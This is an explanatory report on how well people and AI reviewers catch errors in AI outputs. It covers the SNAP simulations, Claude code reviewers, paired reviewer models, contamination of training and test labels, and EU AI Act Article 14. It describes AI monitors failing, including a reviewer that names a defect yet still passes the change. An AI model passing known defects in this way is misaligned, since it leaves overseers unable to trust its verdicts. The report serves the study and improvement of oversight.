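At 1,000 outputs a day, the reviewer with flags has 188 minutes to spare. That is enough to check about 92 of the 950 unflagged outputs, which would turn up less than one error a day. This is an inefficient way to catch errors, but it shows the organisation what the flags miss. Over 20 working days, the reviewer should find about 15 unflagged errors. If they find 40, the system is flagging only about 60% of errors.

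### A simulation of food benefits

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated this kind of sorting for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income households in the United States buy food. From October 2027, states will have to pay part of the benefits if overpayments and underpayments reach 6% of the total. Experienced staff can recheck cases before any money goes out, but no state has enough staff to recheck every case.

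The simulation compared three ways of using reviewers' time. Statistical risk scores rank cases by how likely they are to contain an error, but the reviewer still has to search each case to find it. AI flags point to a specific discrepancy, such as a wage that does not match the payslip. In the combined method, reviewers check the flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then search the cases without flags.

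Of the 27 jurisdictions at or above the 6% threshold, the combined method brought 26 below it, risk scores alone brought 25, and flags alone brought 19. Where both the combined method and risk scores alone worked, risk scores alone typically cost about seven times as much. Flags alone failed in some states because many errors don't show up in the file. If an applicant never mentions a second job, an AI system has no document to compare with the claim.

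The sevenfold difference depends on assumptions about a flagging system that nobody has tested on real case files. Chohlas-Wood assumed that the system would flag 80% of the errors visible in a file and that 80% of its flags would be right, as in the calculation above. The simulation also assumed that checking a flag takes 5 minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time, while checking one part of a case without a flag takes 10 minutes and succeeds 50% of the time. When Chohlas-Wood varied these figures one at a time, the combined method stayed cheaper in most places. But the number of jurisdictions that flags alone could bring below 6% ranged from 14 to 27, depending on which errors the system could detect.

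The simulation also leaves out the time it takes to correct errors, on the grounds that a given error takes as long to correct however someone found it. That is reasonable for comparing review methods, but it overstates the share of total staff costs that a state would save. Suppose that finding a set of errors takes 70 hours of checking with risk scores alone and 10 with the combined method, and correcting them takes another 30 hours either way. The totals are 100 and 40 hours, so using risk scores alone takes 2.5 times as long, rather than seven times.

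In five states, using flags alone could cost less than the combined method, because reviewers first checked the kinds of error that had cost the most in the past. So it can help to sort flags by how much harm an error would do as well as how likely it is.

### From AI critics to AI gatekeepers

Researchers in scalable oversight have long hoped that AI systems could help people check other AI systems. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to critique summaries. People who read the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people without them. In 2024, OpenAI presented CriticGPT, a model trained to find bugs in code. Reviewers who used it wrote more complete critiques than reviewers without it, and raised fewer false problems than the model alone.

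In both projects, a person read the output alongside the critique. Many organisations now use AI reviewers to decide which outputs a person sees. If the reviewer misses an error, a person may never check that output, so the reviewer's rate of missed errors matters much more than the critic's did in those projects.

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, measured in November how often three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models accepted wrong code changes. The models reviewed 90 changes that AI agents had written for Django, a web framework. All the changes had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests or a later recheck. The models could run the code and write their own tests. Each reviewed every change at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does before answering. They accepted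 between 45% and 78% of the wrong changes, depending on the model and the setting.

Some of these acceptances may not have been mistakes. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required what the failing test checks, though an AI model made that judgement and no person confirmed it. Even without those 32, the largest model, Opus, accepted 9 of the remaining 23 at medium effort.

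Even a low false-alarm rate can make most flags wrong when correct outputs far outnumber wrong ones. At medium effort, Opus rejected 2 of the 35 correct changes, or about 6%. With Opus's rates in the capacity calculation, 1,000 outputs would produce about 81 flags, of which only a third would be right. The reviewer would fix 21 errors instead of 32, in about the same time. For 80% of flags to be right, the system could wrongly flag only about 1% of the correct outputs.

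Less accurate flags also affect whether checking or repairing takes more of the reviewer's time. If a check takes 2 minutes and a repair takes 6, repairs take more than half the time only when over 42% of flags are right. When one-third are right, checking still takes longer. Even so, the reviewer fixes 21 errors, more than twice as many as without flags. An organisation should therefore measure how often its flags are right before deciding whether to work on checks or repairs.

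In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong change, the AI reviewer described the defect but still passed the change. A person who sees only "pass" or "fail" would miss these descriptions. Sending every change with a described concern to a person would catch more errors but also create more false alarms. Shen and colleagues did not report how often the AI reviewers described concerns about correct changes that they passed.

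### Adding a second model

Two AI reviewers should catch more errors than one if they miss different things. Song (2026) tested this in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, using 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) with 150 planted errors. According to the study's records, Claude Opus 4.6 had produced the work. A new session of the same model found 56 of the errors, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 64. Together they found 85 (56.7%), while two sessions of Claude together found only 64 (42.7%).

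This does not show that variety helped, because GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. Two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 errors in 29 of the pieces, and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 56.7% is also the highest result Song got from pairing different runs of the two models, and the lowest was 44.7%.

The models also missed many of the same errors. In this test, 65 of the 150 errors got past both models, compared with about 54 if each had missed errors independently of the other. An organisation that multiplies the two miss rates to estimate how many errors get past both models will therefore be too optimistic. An automatic matching program did the counting and may have made mistakes.

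The four reviewers that Song compared by type of error found 14% to 21% of missing functions, which were among the hardest errors to find, and 35% to 58% of factual errors. People also find omissions hard to notice, so a second model gives human reviewers little help with the errors where they need it most.

Each extra model also adds work for people. About seven in ten problems that each of the two models reported did not match a planted error, though some may have been real faults that nobody had planted. The models' severity ratings helped little in sorting them. Reviewer models from families other than Claude rated 70% of their correct findings as major or critical, but also 55% of the rest.

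### Judgements without a reliable answer

The capacity calculation assumes that someone can tell whether an output is wrong, but for some work, experts cannot agree on that. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers judged research proposals written by an AI model. Before discussion, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of other researchers only 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

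Agreement rose to 68% when researchers had discussed the proposals in pairs, revised their scores and reported strong confidence. Some disagreements came from misreading the text, which discussion can correct, and others from different opinions about whether a technique would work. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, and limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, on which they estimate that researchers agree 77% of the time. The best AI model they tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choice in 60% of pairs, and most of the other models were close to chance.

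The 77% measures research judgement only in unusually clear cases. An organisation that used Fable 5 to sort proposals would be relying on a weak signal even in those cases, and would have no good way to tell whether the sorting had worked on the rest.

Careful human judgement of this kind also takes a long time. Four researchers each spent about 18 minutes on a set of three proposals and another 12 discussing it, or about 40 minutes of combined work per proposal. At that rate, 480 minutes of combined work would cover 12 proposals. After discussion, the researchers were strongly confident in fewer than a fifth of their comparisons.

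For such work, a reviewer's rejection is an opinion rather than a correction, so an undercorrection rate would mean little. The organisation can instead have people judge separately, discuss only the cases where they differ, and record any disagreement that remains. It can also ask narrower questions. Reviewers may not agree on whether a proposal is promising, but they can check whether the studies it cites exist and whether the planned experiment could answer the proposal's question.

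### When corrections become training data

Many organisations keep the outputs that people have accepted or corrected and use them to train or test the next version of the system. An error that nobody corrected then goes into the data as an approved answer.

This can make a system look much better than it is. In the capacity calculation without flags, the reviewer corrects 9 of 1,000 outputs, so a manager who counts corrections would estimate an error rate of 0.9%, when the true rate is 5%. If output doubles and the reviewer's hours stay the same, the estimate drops to about 0.4%, though the system has not improved. Dividing the corrections by the 214 outputs the reviewer checked gives 4%, and dividing that by 80%, the share of errors that a check reveals, gives the true rate of 5%.

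Training is also affected, because the errors left in the data are the ones people find hardest to see. At the catch rates from the emissions experiment (82% for wrong digits, 31% for figures that broke a rule), reviewers who checked 25 errors of each kind would mark about 5 wrong digits and 17 rule-breaking figures as correct. A model trained on these records would get good guidance about digits and mostly bad guidance about the rules. An error-flagging system trained on the same records would learn not to flag those rule-breaking figures, so reviewers would see even fewer of them.

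Editing can also leave an error in place next to its correction. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025) had 34 IBM employees edit AI-drafted answers to questions about staff policies, the kind of answers used to train customer support chatbots. Half of the drafts were wrong. For a question about hotels on private trips, one draft wrongly said employees could use the company credit card. One participant kept that sentence and added that employees should pay with their own card, so the finished example contained both answers.

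Participants used only 13% of the wrong drafts, compared with 92% of the right ones. Yet their answers averaged 4.3 out of 6 for quality when the draft was wrong, compared with 5.8 when the draft was right. The questions may explain part of this gap, since the same four always had wrong drafts and may have been harder. Asking participants to write their own answer or read the policy first did not significantly reduce the gap.

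### How suggested labels raised a model's score

The same circularity can affect tests. In an experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, 350 people labelled passages from conversations. (Another version of the paper, the source of the figures here, counts 410.) The passages in the main part came from discussions about COVID-19 and vaccination in New York, and people chose from 20 themes, such as wanting to get back to normal. Some saw labels suggested by GPT-4 and others saw none. Five people labelled each passage, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

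The people working without suggestions chose only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had proposed, while those who saw the suggestions chose 81% to 87%, depending on how the screen presented them. The suggestions would also have changed the results of the research: "Basing decisions on data" was one of the rarest themes without them, with 4 passages, but had 19 when people saw GPT-4's labels.

Schroeder and colleagues then used each set of human labels to grade GPT-4. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, its average score was 0.47 against labels from people who had worked unaided and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. GPT-4's answers were identical both times, so the whole gain came from the change in the human labels. The score of Llama 3.1, an open model, rose in the same way, from 0.44 to 0.79, when it was graded against labels from people who had seen its suggestions.

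The unaided labels were not necessarily right, since the themes are matters of interpretation and people working alone may have overlooked some that GPT-4 noticed. Experts might also follow suggestions less readily than the paid online workers in this experiment. Even so, the higher score is not a fair measure of the model, because the model helped to write the answers used to test it.

Full agreement among the five people also rose from 8% to 38% when the screen highlighted GPT-4's labels in advance, mostly because they were following the same suggestions.

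Teams should keep some outputs for testing only and have people label them without seeing any AI answer. This takes longer per output, but the set can be small. For everything else, the records should distinguish outputs that nobody opened, outputs that someone checked and accepted, and outputs that someone corrected. Only the last two belong in training data as human judgements, and even the accepted outputs still contain the errors that reviewers missed.

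### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes part of this a legal duty for high-risk systems, which include many that help decide on jobs, credit or public benefits. Companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to decide not to use the system in a particular case, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop it safely.

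When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, the Act also requires at least two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. Some policing, migration and border uses are exempt.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which covers human oversight, does not apply yet. It was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed that date in July. The high-risk duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). Organisations must already take measures to support AI literacy among staff who work with these systems.

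The article gives reviewers the ability to override and reverse output, but it sets no limit on how long that may take and no minimum share of errors they must catch. A process that requires a written reason and a second signature for each rejection could satisfy a literal reading, but it would be harder to defend as effective oversight if reviewers had half a minute per case. The duty is not yet in force, so no regulator has had to decide which processes comply.

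### Checks on whether oversight is meaningful

An organisation, or someone auditing it, can test a review process without waiting for the law:

- Compare the time reviewers have with the time they need. Checking all 1,000 outputs in the example, with repairs, would take 2,240 minutes, or nearly five people. If one person supposedly reviews every output, they have 29 seconds for each.
- Measure the share of all errors that people fix, including errors that the AI system never flagged. The reviewer with flags fixes 80% of the flagged errors but only 64% of the total. Seeded errors can provide the figure if some of them get past the flagging system.
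- Have someone check a random sample of unflagged outputs without seeing any AI verdict.
- Time an override from the reviewer's first doubt until the new decision takes effect, and compare it with the time an acceptance takes. Then try to reverse a decision from last week, and see whether the reversal reaches every system that used it.
- Look at the records of accepted outputs and ask which ones a person opened. If nobody can tell, the organisation should not describe them as approved by a person or train a model on them as if they were.
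- Find out who can slow the AI system down when the queue grows, and whether they have ever done it. In the example, one reviewer cannot keep up with the repairs beyond 1,600 outputs a day, so someone has to hire more reviewers, make repairs faster or reduce the output before it reaches that level.
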